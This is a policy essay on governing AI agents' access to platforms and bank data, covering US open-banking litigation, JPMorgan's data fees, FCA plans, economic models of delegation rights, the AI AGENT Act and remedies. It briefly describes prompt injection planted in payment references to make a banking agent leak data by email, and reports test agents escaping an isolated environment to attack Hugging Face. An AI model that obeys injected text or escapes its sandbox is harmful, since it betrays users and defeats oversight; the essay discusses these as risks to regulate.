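Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives Americans a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began work on a rule in 2016 and finished it in October 2024. The rule covered credit cards and everyday bank accounts. It required banks to build an interface for outside companies and supply the details needed to start payments, without charging fees. The largest banks originally had to comply by 1 April 2026, but a court moved the deadline to 30 June.

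A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. According to the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), after the change of president the CFPB told Judge Danny Reeves that its own rule was unlawful and asked him to strike it down. In July 2025 it instead asked him to pause the case while it wrote a new rule. The Financial Technology Association, which represents companies that use bank data, had joined the case to defend the original rule.

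On 29 October 2025 Judge Reeves barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. One ground concerned the law's wording, which lets a consumer request data through an "agent, trustee, or representative". The judge reasoned that agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, so "representative" probably has a similar meaning and does not cover every company a customer authorises.

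Another ground was security. The banks objected that the rule covered sensitive payment details, left banks to police the outside companies, let banks refuse access only in narrow circumstances, and did not ban screen scraping. Judge Reeves found that the CFPB had probably acted unlawfully by failing to consider the combined effect of these features. He did not find that the interface would make customers less safe, and he thought the public interest did not clearly favour either side. The complaint about scraping is also a weak reason to block the rule, since scraping continues without the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes the practice as still prevalent in the United States.

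The banks had a stronger complaint about policing. In Britain, the FCA checks a company before the company can approach any bank. The American rule relied largely on companies to certify that they would meet its conditions, so a bank had more reason to worry about who was requesting access and less official help in checking them.

The CFPB also left much of the detail to private bodies. In June 2024 it created a process for recognising standard-setters (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). *Section 1033 Status Tracker* lists the CFPB's January 2025 order recognising the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit whose members include banks, aggregators and app makers. FDX publishes the main American specification for sharing bank data. With FDX recognised, a bank's use of its standards would have counted as evidence that the bank was complying with the rule.

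Such standards could cover not only data formats but also how often an outside company may request data and when a security risk justifies refusing it. Banks and their competitors would therefore have negotiated, inside a private body, the rules on when a bank could turn a competitor away. The CFPB, however, required recognised bodies to balance their members' interests and hear appeals. Judge Reeves thought it was reasonable for the banks to object to fixed deadlines when the standards might not be ready in time. Britain avoided this difficulty by ordering the standards and the access together.

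The CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review in early August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026) reports that in October the proposal was still under review and its text was not public. The appeals against the injunction are on hold until the CFPB finishes.

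It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the old rule in the meantime. Judge Reeves wrote that he was postponing its effective date, but the order at the end of his opinion binds only the CFPB. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, state attorneys general might argue that they can still enforce it. New York legislators have proposed a state law that would ban fees, let banks refuse access only because of a specific, known risk, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in October.

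### JPMorgan sets a price

The CFPB's retreat gave banks an opportunity to charge for customer data. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, sent price lists to the aggregators that connect apps to its customers' accounts. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) put the fees at hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher rates for payments-focused companies.

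JPMorgan had a reasonable point about the volume of requests. According to PaymentsJournal's *Plaid Agrees to Pay JPMorgan Chase Fees to Access Data*, the bank reported 1.89 billion requests in a single month and said customers had directly prompted only a small fraction of them. The rest came from apps checking customers' accounts in the background, at JPMorgan's expense. A charge for each request above a generous allowance would discourage these background checks.

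The cost of the interface does not explain JPMorgan's prices. The CFPB had estimated that complying with its rule would cost banks up to $47 million a year. JPMorgan's first price list was several times higher, even if that estimate was for one large bank. Like Meta's ban on assistants, the prices also depended on what the other company sold. JPMorgan charged payment companies more, although their requests cost no more to answer. Payments from bank accounts compete with cards, and JPMorgan is one of the largest card issuers.

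Plaid, a leading aggregator, agreed in September to pay JPMorgan for data. By mid-November, JPMorgan had contracts with companies that made more than 95% of the requests for its data, according to The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025). "The free market worked," a spokesman said. The aggregators reportedly negotiated lower prices (EMARKETER, *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*). But an aggregator cannot switch to another supplier, because no other bank holds the records of JPMorgan's customers.

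Private agreements can settle liability, insurance and service levels in more detail than a regulation can, and companies could sign them without waiting for one. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that many of the largest banks had already built interfaces to meet customer demand. However, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned that separate deals would weaken competition and prolong screen scraping. The price of access can prolong scraping because an app maker that cannot afford the interface can still ask for the customer's password.

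### Who gained influence, and how long access took

| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits outside companies | FCA | National regulators | Each bank, by contract |
| Common interface | Yes, at the nine largest banks | No, several specifications | FDX's, which is voluntary |
| Price of basic access | Free | Free | Whatever the contract says |
| Time to a working legal right | About three years, from the start of the CMA's investigation to launch | About six years, from the Commission's proposal to the detailed security rules | No right that the CFPB can enforce, 16 years after the law |

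Four months after issuing its price lists, JPMorgan had contracts with nearly all the companies that wanted its data. A company that controls access can act much faster than a regulator, so it can set the terms while a long rulemaking is still under way.

The CFPB's changes of direction are the closest example here of regulatory capture, but it isn't clear that either side captured the agency. It wrote a rule that technology companies liked, then adopted the banks' arguments against it, and then decided to revise it. The last decision came less than three weeks after the news of JPMorgan's fees, while technology and cryptocurrency companies were lobbying the White House to protect free access. The timing suggests that lobbying mattered but doesn't prove it. Both sides have kept up the pressure. The Consumer Bankers Association welcomed the rewrite, saying the old rule had created "real risks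 of fraud, breaches, and consumer harm" (Loyd, in *CBA Welcomes CFPB’s Decision to Revise Biden-Era Section 1033 Rule*). Retailers, who would like a cheaper alternative to cards, joined the Financial Technology Association in supporting data sharing in *Joint Trades 1033 Letter to Acting CFPB Dir. Vought* (2026).

Britain's arrangement proved more durable, partly because the banks had to keep paying for the standards. They had little chance to raise prices during a dispute, because the order had already set the price at zero. The FCA had also checked the outside companies itself, so it gave customers an answer to the banks' security objections that the CFPB could not.

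### Whether any of this covers AI agents

British regulators have gone furthest towards rules for agents but have not yet written any specifically for open banking. In July 2026 the FCA called for tougher AI rules as agents spread through banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, sees a review the FCA had commissioned as a move away from a hands-off approach to agents that make financial decisions. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

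The existing rules would apply to an agent only through the company behind it. If the maker of Ana's agent registered with the FCA, or worked through a company that had, her bank would have to let the agent read her account. The licence covers how the company handles data and claims, but not whether the agent can resist prompt injection. Anyone can put text in Ana's bank records by sending her a penny with a message, and that text could contain an attack. A British payment reference holds only 18 characters, which leaves little room for instructions, but a euro transfer can carry 140. If the agent could also send email, the attack might make it leak what it had read, as with the stranger's calendar invitation.

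In the United States, the CFPB's new proposal could affect agents, though it doesn't mention them. It reportedly lets banks charge for requests beyond a free allowance, which an agent that watches an account all day would use up much faster than a person who checks it weekly. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would preserve access by password and stop banks from refusing it unless the customer had opted out. That could help an agent that logs in as Ana, but it would bring back the weaknesses that Britain's interface removed. The CFPB also has to decide who counts as a consumer's "representative". If it follows Judge Reeves's reading, an AI company might have to accept a duty of loyalty to Ana before it could demand her bank data, and an assistant paid to recommend particular loans would have trouble meeting that condition.

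## Proposals for who should run the layer, and the arguments for each

Hardly anyone in this debate wants a government to run the brokers itself. The proposals differ mainly in how much a private operator may decide alone and how much harm it must cause before a regulator intervenes.

### Let companies build it, and watch them

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alan Chan argues that private companies will build most of what agents need because it makes their products more valuable. People won't give tasks to an agent they can't control, so its developer has good reason to offer spending limits, previews and undo buttons. Websites want to block spam without turning away agents that are buying for customers, so they will pay for ways to tell the two apart. Much of this has already happened without a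 legal requirement, including Anthropic's release of MCP and Google's publication of AP2.

Chan expects companies to do less about risks that don't affect anyone's choice of agent. For example, if many businesses use the same agent to manage their inventory, one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at every business. Companies could pool anonymised reports of how agents behave, and "circuit breakers" could halt agents in an emergency. In finance, the American regulator standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 stock market crash.

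Chan proposes two roles for governments for now. They would let agents verify official IDs, which only governments can make possible, and they would monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, interoperable and neutral, meaning that it works equally well for every agent. If they found problems, they could convene companies to write standards, regulate the companies, or set up their own institutions. Chan doubts that governments should start by setting up institutions, because they may lack the engineers and users may fear surveillance.

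Chan saw no evidence yet of favouritism or barriers to interoperability. Meta's ban on rival assistants and the Android features that Google reserved for itself are now some evidence, so by Chan's reasoning governments should do more than monitor the largest platforms. But Chan does not say what evidence would justify stronger action.

### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to law, told France's competition authority that intervening too early can do as much damage as intervening too late. Its best evidence is that market positions change quickly. ChatGPT had about 86% of chatbot traffic in the year to March 2025, but roughly 65% in January 2026. Meta AI's share was still below 1% that month, even though it is built into WhatsApp.

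ICLE also warns that rules written for established platforms can fail to cover large newer companies. The Digital Markets Act binds Google when Gemini is part of Android, but it may not cover a standalone assistant, however large. A ban on self-preferencing could also weaken a challenger. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the US search case against Google, refused to bar it from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser. He said he would not "hobble Google's competitiveness" when its rivals all promote their own AI.

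Most of this evidence is about which assistant people choose, but the mediation layer determines what that assistant can reach. Even if ChatGPT and Gemini compete fiercely, only one bank holds Ana's records. ICLE itself notes that Luzia and Poke lacked the other routes to users that ChatGPT had.

ICLE accepts that competition law should stop conduct that demonstrably excludes rivals, but Epic's case shows how long that can take. ICLE's caution is most persuasive against detailed rules on agent design, which could soon be out of date, and much less persuasive against an order that restores access a company had recently offered, as in the WhatsApp case. The complaint about uneven coverage is also valid, since ChatGPT can refuse a shop or an MCP server without breaching any DMA duty.

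### The French authority on who controls the standards

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) the day after the Android decision. The opinion puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market for AI agents. The authority still wants regulators to enforce existing law fully before lawmakers add to it. For new problems that need a specific response, it prefers guidelines, or consultations modelled on the DMA proceeding that opened Android, because legislation takes too long.

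The authority agrees that common standards help competition, especially for small websites. No protocol had become the accepted standard by July, though MCP and AP2 seemed the most widely adopted and the Universal Commerce Protocol was quickly gaining adoption.

Most companies that commented on standards feared that a dominant company, or a small group including one, would capture a protocol and impose its terms on everyone else. Some online retailers thought that whoever controlled the standard would control the sector. The authority also sees a risk that a protocol, once written, could remain open on paper while companies stop documenting or updating the connections that depend on it. A shop could then lose a sales channel without any formal refusal.

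*AI agents*, an English summary from the Autorité de la concurrence, recommends that standards for shopping by agents be developed through "transparent, open and collaborative processes", without excessive control by a dominant operator. It also recommends making the standards as open as security and reliability allow.

This test may be too easy to pass. MCP's maintainers discuss proposals publicly and anyone can submit one, yet two Anthropic employees can veto the result. The authority doesn't say whether such a veto is excessive. Its opinion is not binding, but EU competition law treats standard-setting as an agreement between companies, which authorities can prohibit if it unlawfully restricts competition. That power is more useful for punishing the capture of a standard than for preventing it.

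### Why a platform might refuse an agent that helps its users

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to ask who should decide whether Ana may send an agent to do what she is already entitled to do by hand. They define a delegation right as one that Ana can withdraw, under which the agent acts in her name and can do only what she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses her account, so it doesn't entitle anyone to scrape data or demand a new API.

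The model has three parties: a user, an agent's maker and a platform. Each first invests time or money that is worth little outside this relationship. Ana sets up her preferences, the maker adapts its agent to the site, and the platform improves its logins and fraud checks. Together they create a value of

V = B × U^a × A^b × P^c

where U, A and P are the three investments and B sets the scale. The exponents a, b and c measure how much each investment matters, and they add up to less than one, so returns diminish. Each party's cost rises with the square of its investment. The agent also creates a risk that costs r / (1 + sA), where r is the cost if the maker invests nothing and s is how effectively its investment reduces it.

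The parties then bargain over the proceeds. Zhang and Xu divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the three could join. The split depends on what any two of them could achieve without the third.

Suppose, for illustration, that Ana (the user), the agent's maker and the platform could together create $120. Ana and the platform could create $60 without the agent, and the maker and the platform could create $30 through an official integration that didn't use Ana's preparation. Ana and the maker could create $30 without the platform's cooperation if the law protects her right to use the agent, but nothing if the platform may ban it.

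| Who receives it | Platform may ban the agent | User has a right to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | $40 | $45 |
| Agent's maker | $25 | $30 |
| Platform | $55 | $45 |

The total is $120 either way, so the power to ban creates no value but transfers $10 to the platform. The platform can demand a fee just by threatening a ban.

The three parties in the model always reach a deal, so the model explains the threat of a ban better than an actual ban. Advertising is one reason a platform might carry out the threat. Suppose an agent that ignores sponsored listings saves Ana $5 and costs Amazon $3 in advertising revenue. Together they gain $2, but Amazon loses unless somebody compensates it, and millions of separate shoppers can't easily negotiate a payment.

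The power to ban also discourages investment. Suppose an improvement to the agent costs its maker $2.20. It adds $6 to what all three parties create together and $3 to what Ana and the maker could create alone. If the platform can ban the agent, the maker receives a third of the $6, or $2, and doesn't make the improvement. If Ana has a protected right, the maker also receives a sixth of the $3, for a total of $2.50, so the improvement is worth making. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a company invests too little because another can later take part of the return.

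An unconditional right for users causes a different problem, because agent makers then spend too little on safety. A careless agent can harm the platform and other people, but its maker pays for only part of that harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which a platform would have to accept any agent that the user had authorised and that met a published limit on risk, but could refuse any other.

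### When a restriction is efficient

In this model, a platform's control is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs the improvements it discourages. This is most likely when the platform's own systems create most of the value, or when agents endanger people who never agreed to use them. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with messaging. An agent that compares coffee prices mostly affects Ana and the shop, but one that reads her chats also reads what her friends wrote.

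The simulations used values chosen to illustrate the argument, not estimated from real markets. This table compares each arrangement with the best possible outcome.

| Arrangement | Maker's investment | Share of possible welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Platform decides | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User decides | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified agents have access | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Makers invested less under platform control than under user control in all 14 variations Zhang and Xu tried, but the difference appears small in their table. Certification does much better because the standard forces the maker to invest nearly twice as much, and Zhang and Xu assume that the same spending makes an agent both safer and better at its job. A real certificate might require audits and paperwork that don't make an agent any better at shopping for Ana. In a simulation of online shopping, better performance accounted for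 $3.73 billion of the gain from certification, and lower risk for only $0.05 billion. This is a reasonable argument for protecting good agents from arbitrary bans, but it gives very little indication of how much security certification would provide.

The certifier would also have to choose its standard well. Certification beat both alternatives over only about 17% of the range that Zhang and Xu tested. If the standard is too lenient, the outcome resembles user control, and if it is too strict, makers give up on meeting it and control returns to the platform. Even the best standard was stricter than a maker would choose to meet on its own, so makers might need an inducement, such as a subsidy or reduced liability.

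### The argument for a right to send an agent

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, reach a similar position from moral and legal principles. They argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and that a platform should have to justify a refusal. Ana's agent only uses access she already has, much as her browser does, and her choice of browser shouldn't usually affect whether a site serves her.

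They also compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. That comparison is weaker, because the patient can't decide, while Ana could order her own coffee. It fits much better if a disability makes the site hard for her to use. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people.

One objection is that platforms may forbid Ana from lending her account to a friend, so they should be able to forbid her from lending it to an agent. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas software would not have. That is true, but the company behind the software may earn commissions or want the data. Pattison and colleagues would withdraw protection from an agent that collected training data for its maker while running Ana's errand, because she never authorised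 that. A platform can't easily see what happens on the maker's servers, so somebody would need the power to inspect them.

The presumption has conditions. Agents have to identify themselves and show who authorised them, or at least that somebody did, even though a person could visit anonymously. Platforms have to disclose which agents they block and why. A restriction must respond to a concrete risk, which past incidents or safety tests can demonstrate. It must also be the mildest measure that works, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits.

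Several exceptions would pass this test. A site could restrict agents that overload it, commit fraud, buy controlled substances or expose other people's private information. It could stop an agent from doing anything that would be illegal for the user, such as insider trading. Support groups and similar places could exclude agents because their members come to talk to people. In March 2026 Wikipedia's volunteers banned an agent that had been writing and editing articles, and Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles. But a platform could not block agents to protect its own assistant or keep users' data locked in.

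Some platforms have said that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. That justifies a limit on requests, and perhaps a charge, but not excluding an agent that stays within the limit.

Advertising is a harder case. Pattison and colleagues think lost ad revenue may be a poor reason to block agents, because people may lawfully use ad blockers, and sites could license their content or charge agents tiny fees instead. But many people don't use ad blockers, and if most readers sent agents, a small publisher could lose its income before the fees brought in much money. Pattison and colleagues would allow restrictions based on cost in such cases. A fee is milder than a ban, but Meta's charges on WhatsApp show that a high enough fee can have the same effect, so an independent reviewer would need to be able to check it.

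American law offers little support for a general right of access. In its 2004 *Trinko* decision, the Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could still treat secret blocking as deceptive, for example if a company sold subscriptions as full access while quietly turning agents away. That would require companies to disclose the blocking but not to stop it, so a right of access would need a new law.

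### A bill that combines several remedies

The "delegability" section of the June 2026 draft of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let people designate a "custodial user agent" to act for them online, according to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) describes how it would work. The FTC would set security and identity standards and approve independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let users choose at least one provider that met the standards. Each agent would have to be traceable to a human operator, serve its user's best interests, and let the user grant and withdraw permission.

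The words "at least one" could let a platform comply by accepting a single provider, and it would probably pick the one that threatened it least.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the hope behind the bill, that independent agents could be "a computational counterweight to platform domination". The agents could find better deals and steer people past manipulative designs, but only if shops were not paying the agents' makers.

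Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July. On the same day, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill. The attack is a good reason to worry about agents but a weak argument for this bill, because a list of approved consumer agents would not have restrained a developer's own experiments. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, someone will have to introduce it again.

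### Six remedies and what they cost

Some proposed remedies give one of the five jobs to someone else, while others leave the jobs with the operator and change how it does them.

| Remedy | Job it moves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bar operators from competing | None; the operator gives up its rival product instead | Years of litigation and the loss of useful integration |
| Non-discrimination duties | Part of writing the rules, to a legislature or regulator | Slow, expensive supervision |
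| Independent certifiers | Admitting agents | Testing fees, and delay whenever an agent changes |
| Outside appeals | Hearing appeals | Staff, and the risk of readmitting a dangerous agent |
| Public logs | None; outsiders can check how operators admit agents and enforce rules | Little money, but some risk to privacy and security |
| Duties of loyalty | Part of writing the rules for agents' makers, to a legislature, with disputes going to court | Litigation, and probably fewer free agents |

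**Barring operators from competing.** The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. The most drastic structural answer is to bar a company that controls access from competing with those who need it. Lina Khan, who once worked at the institute and later chaired the FTC, made the general case for such a ban in a 2019 article on separating platforms from commerce. A ban removes the operator's conflict of interest, so regulators don't have to examine every refusal of access for signs of it.

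The idea dates back at least to 1906, when Congress barred American railroads from carrying most goods they had produced, because they had been favouring their own coal over that of independent mines. Three years later, the Supreme Court weakened the rule by letting railroads carry coal from companies in which they merely owned shares. A modern version would face similar attempts to get round it.

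Applied to agents, separation might force Google to sell either Android or Gemini. Users would lose whatever benefit comes from designing the two together, and the sale could take years. Separation would also leave some conflicts of interest in place. Even if Amazon had no shopping assistant, it would lose advertising revenue when Comet ignored its sponsored listings, and Visa could still favour agents that pay by card. Separation therefore best suits cases where the operator excludes agents mainly because it has a rival product, and where milder rules have failed.

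**Non-discrimination duties** let a company keep its own assistant if it treats rivals equally. Google now has such a duty on Android in the EU. In June, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar revived a bill on online platform competition, and Roll Call reported that industry was fighting it again (*Online competition measure again draws industry opposition*, 2026).

The duty is easy to write but takes a lot of work to supervise, because a regulator has to compare speed, reliability, warnings and fees for the company's own assistant and everyone else's, and do so again after each update. The duty would be dangerous without a security exception, but most disputes will be about that exception. The duty also doesn't cover a feature that the operator withholds from everyone, like Siri AI in Europe.

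**Independent certifiers.** An outside certifier would take admission decisions away from the platform, which has the most obvious reason to refuse. Zhang and Xu think a platform can reasonably review low-risk connections itself, since it knows its own systems best. They favour independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents or when a refusal could affect a whole market. They expect a government would be too slow to do the testing itself and would know too little about the systems.

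Certifiers have their own conflicts of interest. If developers choose and pay them, a lenient certifier will attract more business. A certifier's approval can also create false confidence, since DigiNotar passed its audits before it collapsed. Random retesting by a public authority would help, as would making certifiers pay part of the loss when an agent they negligently approved causes harm. Either would raise fees, which a large AI company would hardly notice but a startup might not be able to afford. Testing could be lighter for agents that only read product pages and stricter for those that spend money or send messages.

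**Outside appeals** are the remedy that would change the least about how the layer runs. The platform could still suspend an agent at once, but someone it did not appoint would review the decision. The suspension could stay in force during the appeal, so that an attacker could not regain access just by filing one.

A body that settles disputes between agent makers and platforms would have to work quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act lets people take disputes over removed posts to certified outside bodies, but these normally have up to 90 days to decide, and their decisions don't bind the platform. An agent's maker could lose most of its customers in that time. It would need a binding decision within a couple of weeks, which would require a permanent panel that includes engineers. A small levy on the largest platforms could pay for the panel.

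**Public logs.** An appeal body would work better if operators published their decisions. A log could record test results, how long each agent waited, and why any were refused, including the operator's own agents. It should contain decisions about agents, not users' actions, such as moving a meeting, which the public doesn't need to know. Operators would also need to delay some details, because an exact account of how they caught a malicious agent would help the next one. Publishing the rest would take little effort compared with the other remedies, but it wouldn't force an operator to correct anything.

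**Duties of loyalty.** A duty of loyalty would restrain the agent's maker, which can also betray Ana, whereas the other remedies mostly restrain the platform. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, people such as trustees who are legally required to put someone else's interests before their own. The duty would forbid an agent to send Ana to a more expensive shop because the shop paid its maker a commission.

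A breach would be difficult to prove because an agent weighs price, quality and delivery time in ways that even its maker may struggle to explain. Makers could reduce the doubt by disclosing commissions and keeping records of the options an agent rejected. The duty would also threaten free, ad-funded agents, which might leave people who can't pay with a worse agent or none. The duty can't stop prompt injection, but a maker that ignored a known weakness would find it harder to argue that it had looked after its users.

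A duty of loyalty doesn't require platforms to admit the agent, but it would answer one of their better objections, which is that they can't tell whom the agent really serves.
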